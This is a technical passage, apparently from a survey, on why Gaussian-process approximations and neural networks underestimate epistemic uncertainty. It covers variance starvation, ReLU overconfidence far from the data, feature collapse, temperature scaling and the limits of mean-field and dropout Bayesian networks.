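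Terenin thinks the name "variance starvation" is misleading, because the same lack of flexibility can make error bars far too wide. In his example, ten observations were enough to cause considerable error. The mean oscillated where it should have been smooth, and the error bars grew too slowly away from the data.

### Bayesian regression on a network's last layer

The last layer of a neural network for regression is usually a linear model too. The earlier layers turn an input into M numbers, the outputs of the last hidden layer, and the prediction is a weighted sum of these. In *Scalable Bayesian Optimization Using Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Snoek and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way and then used Bayesian linear regression for the last layer's weights, keeping the earlier layers fixed. The computing time for this regression grows only linearly with the number of observations.

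Antorán Cabiscol derives the variance of such a regression for any fixed features. With standard normal priors on the weights, the formula above gives this variance if φ(x) is now the last hidden layer's outputs, so the argument about directions still applies. If the layer has 50 units, 200 observations with evenly spread feature vectors of length 1 reduce the average variance to 0.0025. Wang and colleagues list the method of Snoek and colleagues among those that misestimate confidence bounds.

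Random Fourier features give every input a prior variance of 1, but in a network the prior variance is the squared length of the feature vector φ(x), which depends on the input. If the hidden units are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, their outputs can grow in proportion to the distance from the data. Doubling the distance then roughly quadruples the variance, even after the data have constrained the weights in every direction. If the units have bounded outputs, as with the hyperbolic tangent, the variance levels off.

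Learned features also do not approximate a kernel chosen in advance, so a last-layer model has no exact GP against which to measure a shortfall in variance. Random features do have this reference, and their approximation to it improves as M grows. Widening the last layer does not bring the variance closer to a known correct value.

The regression also leaves out uncertainty about the features. The network learned them from the same observations, but the formula treats them as known, so this part of the epistemic uncertainty is missing even when there are far more features than observations. Variational last layers, which fit the features and a distribution over the last weights together, still predict with a finite set of features. Feature collapse is a separate problem that can also make the variance low. The network gives an unfamiliar input nearly the same features as a familiar one, so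 a few observations are enough to make the model confident about both.

### Choosing the frequencies by quadrature

One remedy is to approximate the kernel more accurately with the same number of features. In *Efficient High Dimensional Bayesian Optimization with Additivity and Quadrature Fourier Features*, Mutný and Krause (2018) calculate the same average over frequencies by Gauss–Hermite quadrature, a standard method of numerical integration. The method prescribes q frequencies and a weight for each. Each frequency again gives a cosine and a sine feature, now scaled by the square root of its weight.

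For a Gaussian kernel on the interval from 0 to 1, they prove that the error of the approximate kernel is at most

√(π/2) · (e/(4ℓ²q))^q

With a lengthscale of ℓ = 0.2 and 34 frequencies (68 features), the bound is below 10⁻¹⁰, whereas 68 random features typically have an error of about 0.12. The bound starts to fall quickly only once q exceeds roughly 1/ℓ², so short lengthscales need many more frequencies.

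The model still has finitely many features, and enough data can determine all their weights. On the chosen interval this does no harm, because the approximate kernel closely matches the exact one for every pair of inputs, and the variance also matches if the kernel error is small enough for the number of observations. Mutný and Krause repeated the example of Wang and colleagues with 1,024 observations, and quadrature features reproduced the exact GP's confidence bounds with fewer features than the random set that failed. The guarantee does not hold outside the interval, and inside it the method also reproduces any overconfidence that comes from the Gaussian kernel itself.

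The kernel approximation must become more accurate as the amount of data grows. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2019), in *Bayesian Optimization under Heavy-tailed Payoffs*, prove a performance guarantee for a version of the upper confidence bound if the kernel error shrinks at least as fast as 1/T⁶ over T queries. Quadrature meets this condition with a number of features proportional to (log T)^d in d dimensions. Random features would need on the order of T¹² features, because their error falls as 1/√M with M features. The proof shows only that the condition is sufficient, so random features may still work without meeting it.

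The main limitation is dimension, because the frequencies form a grid. With ten frequencies along each axis, there are 20 features in one dimension and 200,000 in five. Mutný and Krause recommend the method for up to about five dimensions, or for functions that are sums of parts with a few variables each. *Spectral Bounds for Kernel Quadrature* (2026) uses the grid's product structure to store it much more compactly. Gauss–Hermite quadrature is also inefficient for rapidly oscillating functions, which arise here when two inputs are many lengthscales apart. *Trigonometric Quadrature Fourier Features for Scalable Gaussian Process Regression* (2023) proposes a different integration rule for this reason.

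Random features generally did well in the optimisation experiments of Mutný and Krause, but failed in a test that began with more observations than features, all placed in one part of the domain. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (2020) reports a possible further example. On a pendulum-balancing task, a method that explores by favouring uncertain outcomes did worse than a purely greedy one when it used 1,296 random features, but not when it used 625 quadrature features. The paper suggests variance starvation as a possible reason, but does not measure the variance directly.

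### Restoring the variance that Nyström features leave out

Nyström features come from observed inputs instead of waves. One chooses m of these inputs and defines

z(x) = K_S^(−1/2) k_S(x)

where K_S is the matrix of kernel values between the chosen inputs and k_S(x) is the vector of kernel values between them and x. The inner product of two such feature vectors equals the kernel exactly whenever one of the two inputs is a chosen one. Far from all the chosen inputs, z(x) shrinks to zero. The linear model then has almost no variance there even before it sees any data, because the features cannot represent a function that varies in that region.

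Calandriello, Carratino and colleagues (2019), in *Gaussian Process Optimization with Adaptive Sketching*, correct this by including the part of the prior variance that the features miss. With Z for the n-by-m matrix of the training inputs' features, and in the notation used here, the corrected variance is

v(x) = k(x,x) − z(x)ᵀz(x) + σ² z(x)ᵀ(ZᵀZ + σ²I)⁻¹z(x)

The last term is the variance of the linear model. The first two terms together, called the residual, are the variance an exact GP would still have at x after conditioning on the function's noise-free values at the chosen inputs.

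Take a Gaussian kernel with lengthscale 1, one observation at 0 with noise variance 0.01, and 0 as the only chosen input. At x = 3, the linear model alone gives a variance of about 0.000001. Adding the residual of 0.9999 gives the exact GP's variance.

The residual cannot correct the variance at a chosen input, because it is zero there. The formula then gives the same variance as the SVGP, the inducing-point method that can be overconfident at an inducing point far from the data. Calandriello and colleagues avoid this by choosing only among inputs that the algorithm has already queried. After each query they select a new set at random, including each past input with a probability proportional to its current variance. This favours inputs that the others do not already account for. They prove that, with high probability, the approximate variance stays within a factor of (1 + ε)/(1 − ε) of the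 exact one, for a chosen accuracy ε. With ε = 0.5, the approximate variance can be anywhere between a third of and three times the exact value.

Mutný and Krause had argued that features built from past observations are unsuitable for Bayesian optimisation, because they are accurate everywhere only if the data cover the whole domain. The residual largely removes this problem by supplying the variance away from the data, so the features need not be accurate there. The method also works with any kernel and uses no grid that grows with the dimension.

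The correction has a disadvantage for Thompson sampling, which requires drawing whole functions from a consistent distribution. Calandriello and colleagues point out that the corrected mean and variance do not in general belong to any GP. They are enough to compute an upper confidence bound, but they do not provide such a distribution.

### Joining a random-feature prior to an exact update

Wilson and colleagues draw whole functions while using random features only for the prior. They rely on Matheron's rule, a result from geostatistics that turns a draw from the prior into a draw from the posterior. In the notation used here,

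g(x) = f(x) + k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹(y − f(X) − e)

The calculation first draws a function f from the prior, then draws noise e, with one value of variance σ² for each observation. The vector f(X) contains f's values at the training inputs, so the last bracket is the gap between the real observations and the simulated ones. The formula adds a correction, built from the exact kernel, that moves f towards the data. If f comes from the exact prior, g is an exact posterior sample.

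The earlier example with the value 1 observed at 0, without noise, gives

g(x) = f(x) + exp(−x²/2)(1 − f(0))

At x = 0 this function equals 1 for every draw. At x = 3 the correction is 0.011 times the gap, so the function there is almost the same as the original draw from the prior. Its variance at x is 1 − exp(−x²), the same as the exact GP's.

In practice f comes from random Fourier features, which represent a stationary prior well. The correction uses one kernel function for each observation, so its flexibility grows with the data. Far from the data the correction fades, and the only remaining error comes from approximating the prior. That error does not grow with the number of observations.

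To test this, Wilson and colleagues compared 100,000 sampled functions with the exact posterior at 1,024 inputs, and repeated this 64 times. They gave the random-feature model as many features as the new method had waves and kernel functions combined. As the data grew, samples from the random-feature model moved away from the exact posterior, especially in higher dimensions, while the new method kept its accuracy or improved. In Thompson sampling on functions drawn from known GPs, the random-feature model collapsed when there were many observations relative to features, and it often did worse than simpler alternatives. The new method matched or beat its competitors in every case they tried. These tests all used the correct kernel, so they measure the effect of the approximation without errors from a badly chosen kernel.

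The exact update takes O(n³) time, but the algorithm solves for it only once per data set. Wilson and colleagues also give a version with inducing points for large data sets, and *Sampling from Gaussian Process Posteriors using Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) replaces the exact solution with an iterative one. Terenin, who worked on the method, thinks it largely resolves variance starvation where it applies.

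### Keeping more features than observations

The most direct remedy is to use so many features that the data cannot determine every direction. In the idealised case, n observations leave about 1 − n/M of the variance in a model with M features, so keeping 95% of it after 5,000 observations takes 100,000 features. Antorán Cabiscol notes that a good approximation often needs far more features than observations. The regression then needs at least as much computation as an exact GP, which scales as n³, so there is little reason left to use features.

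Wang and colleagues instead reduce the number of observations per model. Their algorithm cuts the input space into random boxes and fits a separate model to the observations in each. For example, dividing 5,000 observations equally among 50 boxes leaves 100 per model, and 1,000 features per box are then enough to keep about 90% of the variance in the idealised case. Each model is not fitted to data just across the border of its box, so its predictions near the edges are less accurate than they could be. The algorithm draws new boxes in every round so that the borders move.

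They also use tile coding instead of Fourier waves. Tile coding lays several shifted grids over the space and gives each cell a feature that is nonzero only for inputs inside it. An input whose cells contain no observations has a feature vector perpendicular to all the observed ones, so it keeps its full prior variance however much data there are elsewhere. Terenin likewise suggests reducing starvation with features that are nonzero only in a limited region. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the algorithm found good points much faster than Bayesian optimisation with inducing-point GPs, but it differed from its competitors in several other ways, so the tests do not isolate the effect of the extra features.

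Fewer of these remedies are available for a Bayesian last layer. Quadrature, the Nyström residual and the exact update all need a known kernel to supply the variance that the features leave out, and a trained network does not provide one. Widening the last layer is still possible, but helps only if the network maps unfamiliar inputs to features that differ from those of its training data.

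## Why an ordinary trained network is confident on unfamiliar inputs

Training adjusts a neural network's weights to reduce a loss, which is the sum of the errors at the training inputs. An input without a label contributes nothing to that sum, so the loss doesn't directly constrain the output there. The network still produces an output, because the same weights apply to every input. That output depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the training procedure.

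A GP's variance measures how much the functions that fit the observations differ, but ordinary training yields only one function. BALD measures disagreement between the predictions of different sets of weights, so with a single set its score is zero at every input. Anyone selecting queries with an ordinary network must instead use its predicted probabilities or a learned estimate of the noise.

### Regression networks

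A regression network trained on squared error returns one number for each input and no uncertainty at all. A common extension adds a second output for the noise variance, τ²(x), beside the predicted mean m(x). Training then minimises the average over the data of

½ log τ²(x) + (y − m(x))² / (2τ²(x))

A larger τ² reduces the second term and increases the first, so the best value at a training input is the typical squared error there, which estimates aleatoric uncertainty. Away from the data, the network extrapolates this noise estimate as it does the mean. Suppose the noise standard deviation falls from 1 at x = 0 to 0.5 at x = 1, where the data end, and the network's output for log τ continues in a straight line. At x = 3 the predicted standard deviation is then 0.125, smaller than anywhere in the data.

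ReLU networks typically extrapolate in straight lines. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) trained small ReLU networks on points from a sine wave, a line and a parabola. Outside the data, the predictions usually continued the trend at the edge. When they added a layer norm, which rescales the values in a layer to a standard spread, the predictions soon levelled off. They also prove that, for infinitely wide networks, a single layer norm keeps the output, averaged over random starting weights, within a fixed limit at any distance from the data.

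Transformers normally contain layer norms, so their outputs are less likely to grow without limit. But a bounded output can still be wrong, and a noise estimate that levels off at a small value is overconfident.

### ReLU classifiers far from the data

A classifier computes a score for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With two classes, the probability of the first is 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the first class's score minus the second's. A difference of 1 gives a confidence of 73%, 5 gives 99.3%, and 10 gives 99.995%.

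Suppose a classifier with one input has learned the difference d(x) = x from training inputs between −2 and 2. Its confidence on those inputs is at most 88%. At x = 10, five times as far from zero as the furthest training input, its confidence is 99.995%.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that this happens in ReLU classifiers generally. For almost any input x, the confidence in one of the classes tends to 1 as x is multiplied by a growing number α, which moves it away from the origin along a ray.

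The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Each unit is either on or off, and while that pattern stays the same, every score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Each pattern holds on a convex region, and there are finitely many patterns. A straight ray that leaves a convex region can't return to it, so the ray changes region only finitely many times and eventually stays in one. There the score of class k at the point αx is

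α vₖᵀx + aₖ

where the vector vₖ and the constant aₖ no longer change. The class with the largest vₖᵀx pulls ahead of every other class in proportion to α, and the softmax turns these growing differences into certainty. The constants stop mattering, and so does everything about the data except its effect on the slopes.

The theorem requires that no two classes have the same vector vₖ within a region. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a normally trained network. The condition fails where the scores are constant, for example where all the units in one layer of a simple network are off. The words "almost any" exclude rays along which two classes tie for the steepest rise. The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers and the usual pooling, but not layer norm, which is not piecewise linear. With layer norm the score differences may level off,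 but a difference that levels off at 10 still gives 99.995% confidence.

To test the prediction, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by increasing factors until a trained network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Most of the enlarged images had pixel values outside the permitted range. But when the researchers brought the values back into range, ordinary networks' confidence still exceeded 95% on at least 98.7% of the images for each of four datasets.

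A radial basis function network, by contrast, becomes uncertain far from its training data. Each class score is a weighted sum of Gaussian functions centred on the training inputs. Far from all of these inputs, the scores approach zero and every class gets nearly the same probability, much as a GP with a Gaussian kernel returns to its prior. Hein and colleagues also give the distance at which this happens. With ten classes and weights that differ between any two classes by at most 100 in total, every probability is within 0.01 of 0.1 once the nearest training input is at least 3.7 lengthscales away.

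### Other uncertainty scores for ReLU classifiers

Using several networks and a different uncertainty score does not necessarily avoid the problem. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) examined four scores: the highest class probability, the variance of the probabilities across networks, the entropy of the average prediction, and the mutual information on which BALD is based. They showed that, under their assumptions, each score approaches a constant as one input variable grows without limit and the others stay fixed. For the last three scores, which can combine several networks, this holds for both ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, which makes repeated predictions with randomly switched-off units.

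As an input moves away from the training data, each network eventually reaches its own final linear region, where its probabilities stop changing. If each network also becomes certain of one class, the mutual information equals the entropy of their votes. With five networks, it is zero if they all choose the same class and 0.97 bits if they split three to two. This value depends on which class's score has the largest slope in each network, and moving farther from the data no longer changes it.

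Ulmer and Cinà's proof needs stricter assumptions than that of Hein and colleagues. In the final region, every class score in every network must depend on every input variable, so the matrix of slopes can't contain a zero. In one two-dimensional illustration, about 6.3% of the plotted points did not meet this condition. The proof also covers only inputs moved parallel to a coordinate axis. Ulmer and Cinà leave open whether the result extends to discrete inputs or to GELU units, a smooth alternative to the ReLU common in transformers.

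Their conclusion that these methods cannot reliably detect unfamiliar inputs goes further than the theorem, which only rules out a score that keeps rising with distance. A score that settles at a constant would still separate distant inputs from familiar ones if the constant were high enough, which depends on how much the networks disagree. In their plots for a small two-class problem, mutual information was lowest around the training data, as it should be, and an ensemble trained to keep its members different had no large areas of constant uncertainty.

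### Realistic inputs

These results concern inputs that grow without limit, but image pixels and the variables in most Bayesian optimisation problems have fixed ranges. The theorems also do not specify how far out confidence becomes high, so they predict little about an unfamiliar photograph.

*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) argues that two-dimensional pictures of overconfident classifiers are misleading. In two dimensions, the most obvious way to make an outlier is to magnify a training input, and a ReLU network then magnifies its features too. But a photograph of an unfamiliar object usually lacks the patterns that the network has learned to detect, so its features tend to be small or to occur in unusual combinations, both of which tend to reduce confidence.

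The entropy of a classifier's predicted probabilities can help separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. AUROC measures how well it does this, as the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher entropy than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50%. For ResNet-18 networks trained on one of five standard image datasets and tested against the other four, the average was 88.4%. An ordinary classifier's confidence therefore carries information about unfamiliarity, although training doesn't require this.

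Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a similar pattern in eight datasets of images and text. As the inputs became less like the training data, predictions usually moved towards the best constant prediction, which minimises the training loss for a model that ignores its input. For a classifier, this prediction is the overall class frequencies in the training data. For a network with a learned noise output, it is a Gaussian wide enough to cover the training labels as a whole. In their experiments, the predicted variance did rise as the inputs became less familiar.

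Kang and colleagues attribute this to the signal shrinking as it passes through the network. The weights of the later layers respond mainly to the directions that features of training images occupy. Features of unfamiliar images lie partly outside those directions, so less of the signal passes from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the network's constant terms, which produce something close to the best constant prediction.

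This resembles a GP's return to its prior, but it is only a tendency. Kang and colleagues found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to fool the network. The tendency may also be of limited use to an active learner. The variance rises in the noise output, which is treated as aleatoric uncertainty, so a method that removes aleatoric uncertainty before choosing a query would remove this signal too.

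### Feature collapse

In feature collapse, a network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same internal features as familiar ones. Because the earlier layers have removed the difference, the final layers can't give less confident predictions for the unfamiliar inputs, even if they would do so for unfamiliar features.

Suppose inputs have two coordinates and the training labels depend only on the first. A network can fit them with the single feature φ(x) = x₁, which discards the second coordinate. The training input (1, 0) and the new input (1, 50) then have the same feature, although they are 50 units apart. A GP on this feature, with a Gaussian kernel of lengthscale 1 and a noiseless observation at (1, 0), has zero variance at (1, 50), whereas a GP on the original inputs would have almost the full prior variance of 1. If the collapse is only partial, with φ(x) = x₁ + 0.01x₂, the two inputs are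 0.5 apart in feature space and the variance is 0.22.

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, studied this problem in deep kernel learning, which trains a network and a GP on its features together. In a two-dimensional example with two classes, an unconstrained network squeezed the whole plane onto a line, and a point far from both classes landed on top of the training data.

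They also show why the training objective encourages features to collapse together. The GP's log marginal likelihood contains a term for how well the model fits the data and a penalty proportional to the log determinant log |K + σ²I|. Near the end of training the first term is nearly constant, so further improvement has to come from a smaller determinant. For two training inputs with a prior variance of 1, noise variance of 0.01 and correlation ρ, the determinant is 1.0201 − ρ². It falls from 1.02 when the features are unrelated to 0.04 when ρ = 0.99. Training therefore draws the features of the training inputs together. Unfamiliar inputs do not enter the objective, but their features can also collapse onto those of the training inputs when the network discards the directions that distinguish them.

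One test on real images measured how well a model's uncertainty separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street. A deep kernel method with an unconstrained network classified 93.6% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but its AUROC for separating the datasets was 0.498, no better than guessing. With a network constrained to preserve distances, the AUROC was 0.959. The unconstrained version used a different architecture, so the constraint may not account for the whole improvement. An ordinary softmax classifier with an architecture similar to the constrained network's scored 0.932. Severe collapse is therefore possible in an accurate network, but not inevitable.

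Pearce and colleagues tried to estimate how much of the failure on images comes from overlapping features and how much from the softmax. They replaced the entropy score with an estimate of how common an input's last-layer features were in the training data, which raised the average AUROC from 88.4% to 92.6%. They therefore attribute 4.2 points of the original shortfall from a perfect score to the way the softmax treats unfamiliar features. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points to feature overlap, since no score based on the last layer can separate inputs that have the same features there. An imperfect density estimate would inflate the 7.4-point figure. Still, on these image tasks, feature overlap appears to matter more than the extrapolation that Hein and colleagues analysed.

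Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then adapted to a new task showed almost no overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and the density score was close to 100%. However, Pearce and colleagues tested these networks on different datasets, including satellite photographs, pets and flowers, which may have been easier to tell apart. Pretraining probably helps because it gives the network features that its final task does not need.

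A more recent comparison suggests that the choice of pretraining data matters. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image encoders, including versions of DINOv3, on satellite and aerial images, keeping each encoder fixed and training only a simple classifier on its features. On clean images, encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images were as accurate and as well calibrated as those pretrained on ordinary photographs. When artificial cloud, sensor noise or blur was added, the features of the satellite and aerial encoders changed less but lost just as much information about the correct class. For these encoders, about 14% of test images combined an unusually large change in features with a wrong prediction and a confidence above 90%, compared with about 6% for the encoders pretrained on photographs.

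A mild form of the same problem occurs when damaging an image barely changes its features, so the classifier still receives something close to its training inputs. Lehmann and colleagues present this as a hypothesis about the cause, and the evidence is a correlation across encoders from a single run.

### Why temperature scaling does not repair this

Temperature scaling divides all of a classifier's scores by one constant, T, chosen to fit held-out labels. If the network is overconfident on the held-out data, the fitted T is above 1, which lowers the network's confidence on every input.

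Dividing the scores by a temperature T only moves the overconfidence farther from the data. With T = 2, a score difference of 10 becomes 5, and the confidence falls from 99.995% to 99.3%. But the difference grows in proportion to distance in the final linear region, so at roughly twice the distance the confidence is back at 99.995%. Hein and colleagues conclude that no correction of this kind can detect inputs far from the data. Dividing the scores can't undo feature collapse either, because two inputs with the same features still have the same scores afterwards.

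With two classes, temperature scaling does not change which inputs an active learner selects by margin sampling, because the input with the smallest score difference has the smallest margin at any temperature T. With more classes the order can change, but scaling still adds no information about where data are missing.

The fitted T also reflects only the held-out data. Ovadia and colleagues had already found that the benefit of temperature scaling faded as images became more distorted. With newer networks, it can do harm. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent architectures, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, with three older ones on ImageNet and 97 altered versions of it. On ordinary test images, the recent networks were underconfident, whereas the usual problem is overconfidence. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's calibration error there from 0.094 to 0.016.

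Correcting underconfidence requires a temperature T below 1, which raises confidence on every input. Distortion lowers accuracy faster than confidence, so the uncorrected networks, which started out underconfident, became better calibrated as the images got worse. Temperature scaling removed that initial underconfidence, and at the two highest levels of distortion it left EVA's calibration error 0.018 and 0.034 higher than with no correction. The uncorrected networks' good calibration under distortion came partly from two errors cancelling out, so it is weak evidence that they recognise unfamiliar images.

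Lehmann and colleagues found no such safety margin in their satellite tests. The average accuracy of the 16 encoders fell from 84% on clean images to 34% under moderate cloud and 15% under the heaviest, and almost all the classifiers became more overconfident as accuracy fell. This overconfidence persisted after temperature scaling on 400 clean images and in an ensemble of five classifiers, which all used the same fixed features. An approximate Gaussian process on those features roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud, but tripled it on clean images.

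These results are compatible with those of Kang and colleagues, because confidence can fall on unfamiliar inputs and still be too high if accuracy falls faster. Margin sampling can still find unfamiliar inputs to query if confidence is too high everywhere but lowest on those inputs, but not if collapsed features give them the same confidence as familiar ones. A Laplace approximation, which puts a Gaussian distribution over the trained weights, can keep confidence below 1 far from the training data, but it too depends on which differences between inputs the features preserve.

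### Training on artificial outliers

The loss does not constrain the network's output at unfamiliar inputs, so another remedy is to add such inputs to the training set. Hein and colleagues made artificial outliers by smoothing images of random pixels and training images with their pixels shuffled. These outliers made up half of each training batch, and an extra loss term applied to them was smallest when every class got the same probability. A stronger variant first searches near each outlier for the image on which the network is most confident, then trains on that image instead.

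For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the average confidence in the top class was as follows.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise images added | Most confident nearby images added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Random noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
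| Photographs of classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |

With ten classes, 0.100 is the lowest possible confidence, so the network learned what the extra term required on noise. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not fall. Its confidence also dropped on images of house numbers, but not on classrooms or on CIFAR-100, a set of similar small photographs with other classes. Training on outliers lowers confidence on inputs like those outliers, but is not guaranteed to lower it on other inputs.

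The theorem also applies to the stronger method, because it still produces a ReLU network. With this method, the median factor by which noise had to be scaled up to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10, but stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100.

This is a serious limitation for active learning, because the candidates in a pool usually resemble the training data far more than they resemble noise, much as CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10. The method therefore helps least with the inputs a learner is likely to consider. Choosing better outliers would require knowing in advance which regions the data will miss. The low confidence is also a fixed target in the loss, whereas epistemic uncertainty should shrink as labels arrive. If the learner later collects real labels in a region covered by the artificial outliers, the extra term keeps pushing predictions there towards equal probabilities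 until someone removes those outliers from the training set.

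## Bayesian networks, and how approximation removes their uncertainty

A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over all possible settings of its weights, instead of the single setting that ordinary training produces. Its epistemic uncertainty at an input is the spread of predictions across settings drawn from this distribution. Nobody can compute the distribution exactly for a network of useful size, and the most common approximations can lose much of the uncertainty, especially in gaps between data.

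### A distribution over weights

The calculation starts from a prior p(θ), usually an independent Gaussian centred on zero for each weight. Bayes' rule combines it with the data D to give the posterior:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / ∫ p(D | θ) p(θ) dθ

The network's prediction at x is the posterior mean of its output f(x), and v(x) is the posterior variance of f(x).

The numerator is easy to compute for any one setting of the weights. The denominator is an integral over every setting, and it is intractable, usually because it has too many dimensions or no closed-form solution (*From Classical to Topological Neural Networks Under Uncertainty*, 2026). Even a network with one input, 50 hidden units and one output has 151 weights, counting the constant terms. A grid with ten values for each weight would have 10¹⁵¹ points.

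### Two references for the right answer

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws samples from the posterior without computing that integral. It treats the weights as the position of a particle on a surface that is low where the posterior probability is high. It gives the particle a random push, simulates its path using the surface's gradient, and accepts or rejects the new position by a rule that corrects for errors in the simulation. In the long run, the positions follow the posterior distribution.

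HMC is too slow for most practical networks. Wild, Hu and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces*, say it scales poorly because it needs a gradient over the full data set. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, took 250,000 samples for a network with one hidden layer of 50 units and a million for a network with two such layers. They did not use HMC on deeper networks because they could not be confident that it would converge.

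The other reference is the infinite-width network. A unit's input is a sum of many independent random terms, so under suitable conditions it becomes Gaussian as the previous layer gets wider. If the prior variance of each weight is a constant divided by the number of inputs to its layer, the network becomes a GP whose kernel depends on the architecture. The GP update then gives its exact posterior. The scaling matters because, with a prior variance of 1 for every weight, the output of a network with four hidden layers of 50 units has a prior standard deviation of about 1,000 at the origin.

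The prior variance of this GP grows with distance from the origin, so its uncertainty does not return to a fixed level far from the data. For one input, one ReLU hidden layer, a weight constant of 2 and a variance of 1 for the constant terms, the prior variance is 2 + 2x². The posterior variance also rises in gaps between observations. Noiseless observations at −1 and 1 reduce the variance at those points to zero but leave 0.33 at x = 0.

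Foong and colleagues compared the two references, HMC and the infinite-width GP, on a regression problem with two clusters of inputs, using one hidden layer of 50 units. The predictions were almost indistinguishable, and both had much higher variance between the clusters than at them. An approximation that does not show this rise is therefore missing uncertainty that is present in the Bayesian model.

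### Independent Gaussians and random dropout

Variational inference replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. Mean-field variational inference uses independent Gaussians, one for each weight, and adjusts their means and variances to maximise

Σᵢ E_q[log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)] − KL(q ‖ p)

Here q is the approximate distribution and p is the prior. The first term rewards weights that fit the data, and the second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, penalises q for differing from the prior. The method stores two numbers per weight. A Gaussian that also included correlations between weights would need about 500 billion numbers for a network with a million weights.

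Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units during both training and prediction, and uses the variance of its repeated predictions as the epistemic uncertainty. *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues, 2021) describes a version that switches off individual weights. The approximate posterior is then a finite set of points, each made by setting some of the same trained weights to zero. In the paper's example with ten weights, none of the 1,024 possible functions was the true one.

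The user usually chooses the dropout rate, so the data influence the spread only through the trained weights. If dropout removes a unit with probability p, and the unit's outgoing weight is w, the variance of that weight is p(1 − p)w². More data need not reduce this variance. Foong and colleagues cite a finding by Osband and colleagues that duplicating the data leaves the dropout prediction unchanged, whereas it would narrow the exact posterior.

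### Why the variance cannot rise in a gap

For networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, Foong and colleagues prove that neither approximation can represent a large rise in variance between certain points where the variance is low. If dropout does not remove any inputs, v(x) is convex in x, so its value anywhere on a straight line between two points is at most the larger of its values at those points.

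The network's output is

f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ max(0, aᵢ(x)) + b

where aᵢ(x) is the input to hidden unit i, a linear function of x plus a constant. Dropout leaves the first layer's weights fixed, so only the output weights wᵢ vary, and they vary independently. The variance of a sum of independent terms is the sum of their variances:

v(x) = Σᵢ Var(wᵢ) max(0, aᵢ(x))² + Var(b)

Each squared term is zero on one side of a boundary and a rising parabola on the other, so it is convex. The weights in the sum are variances, which are never negative, and a sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex, which completes the proof.

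Correlations between the weights would add terms to the output variance that can be negative. For example, suppose three hidden units have outputs max(0, x + 1), max(0, x) and max(0, x − 1), and their output weights are z, −2z and z, where z is a standard normal variable. The network's output is then z times a tent-shaped function that is 1 at x = 0 and zero for x ≤ −1 and x ≥ 1. Its variance is 1 in the middle of the gap and zero at both ends. If the weights keep their individual variances of 1, 4 and 1 but become independent, the variance at x = 1 rises from 0 to 8. Reducing it to 0.01 would require the first weight's variance to be at most 0.0025, which would also limit the variance at x = 0 to 0.0025.

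A workshop paper by Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, explains the same problem more generally. For the functions to differ in a gap and still agree at the data, a change in one weight must be offset by changes in others. Weights that vary independently cannot offset each other in this way, so any uncertainty they add in the gap also worsens the fit at the data.

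In mean-field inference the first layer's weights vary as well, and the bound is slightly weaker. For a point r between p and q,

v(r) ≤ v(p) + v(q)

This holds on lines through the origin, if r is closer to the origin than p and q are. It also holds on lines perpendicular to a plane where one input coordinate is zero, if r is closer to that plane than p and q are. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both p and q, it can be at most 0.14 at r.

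The proof splits the variance into two parts. The average variance due to the output weights is convex, as before. The part due to the first layer is a sum over hidden units. Each unit's contribution grows in at least one direction away from the crossing point, and on that side it is at least as large as at the mirror-image point on the other side. Each contribution at r is therefore no greater than its value at one of the two ends, and adding up the contributions gives the bound.

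In the example with noiseless observations at −1 and 1, if mean-field inference gives almost no variance at the observations, it must also give almost none at 0, where the infinite-width network has a variance of 0.33. A better optimiser or a different prior cannot change this, because the bound holds for every choice of means and variances. The bound does not prevent the variance from growing beyond the range of the data.

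The mean-field theorem doesn't cover most lines, but in tests with five-dimensional inputs, Foong and colleagues found similar behaviour on lines between randomly placed clusters. In many dimensions, few inputs may also lie strictly between others, so the theorems alone don't show how much harm to expect there.

### What depth allows and what training finds

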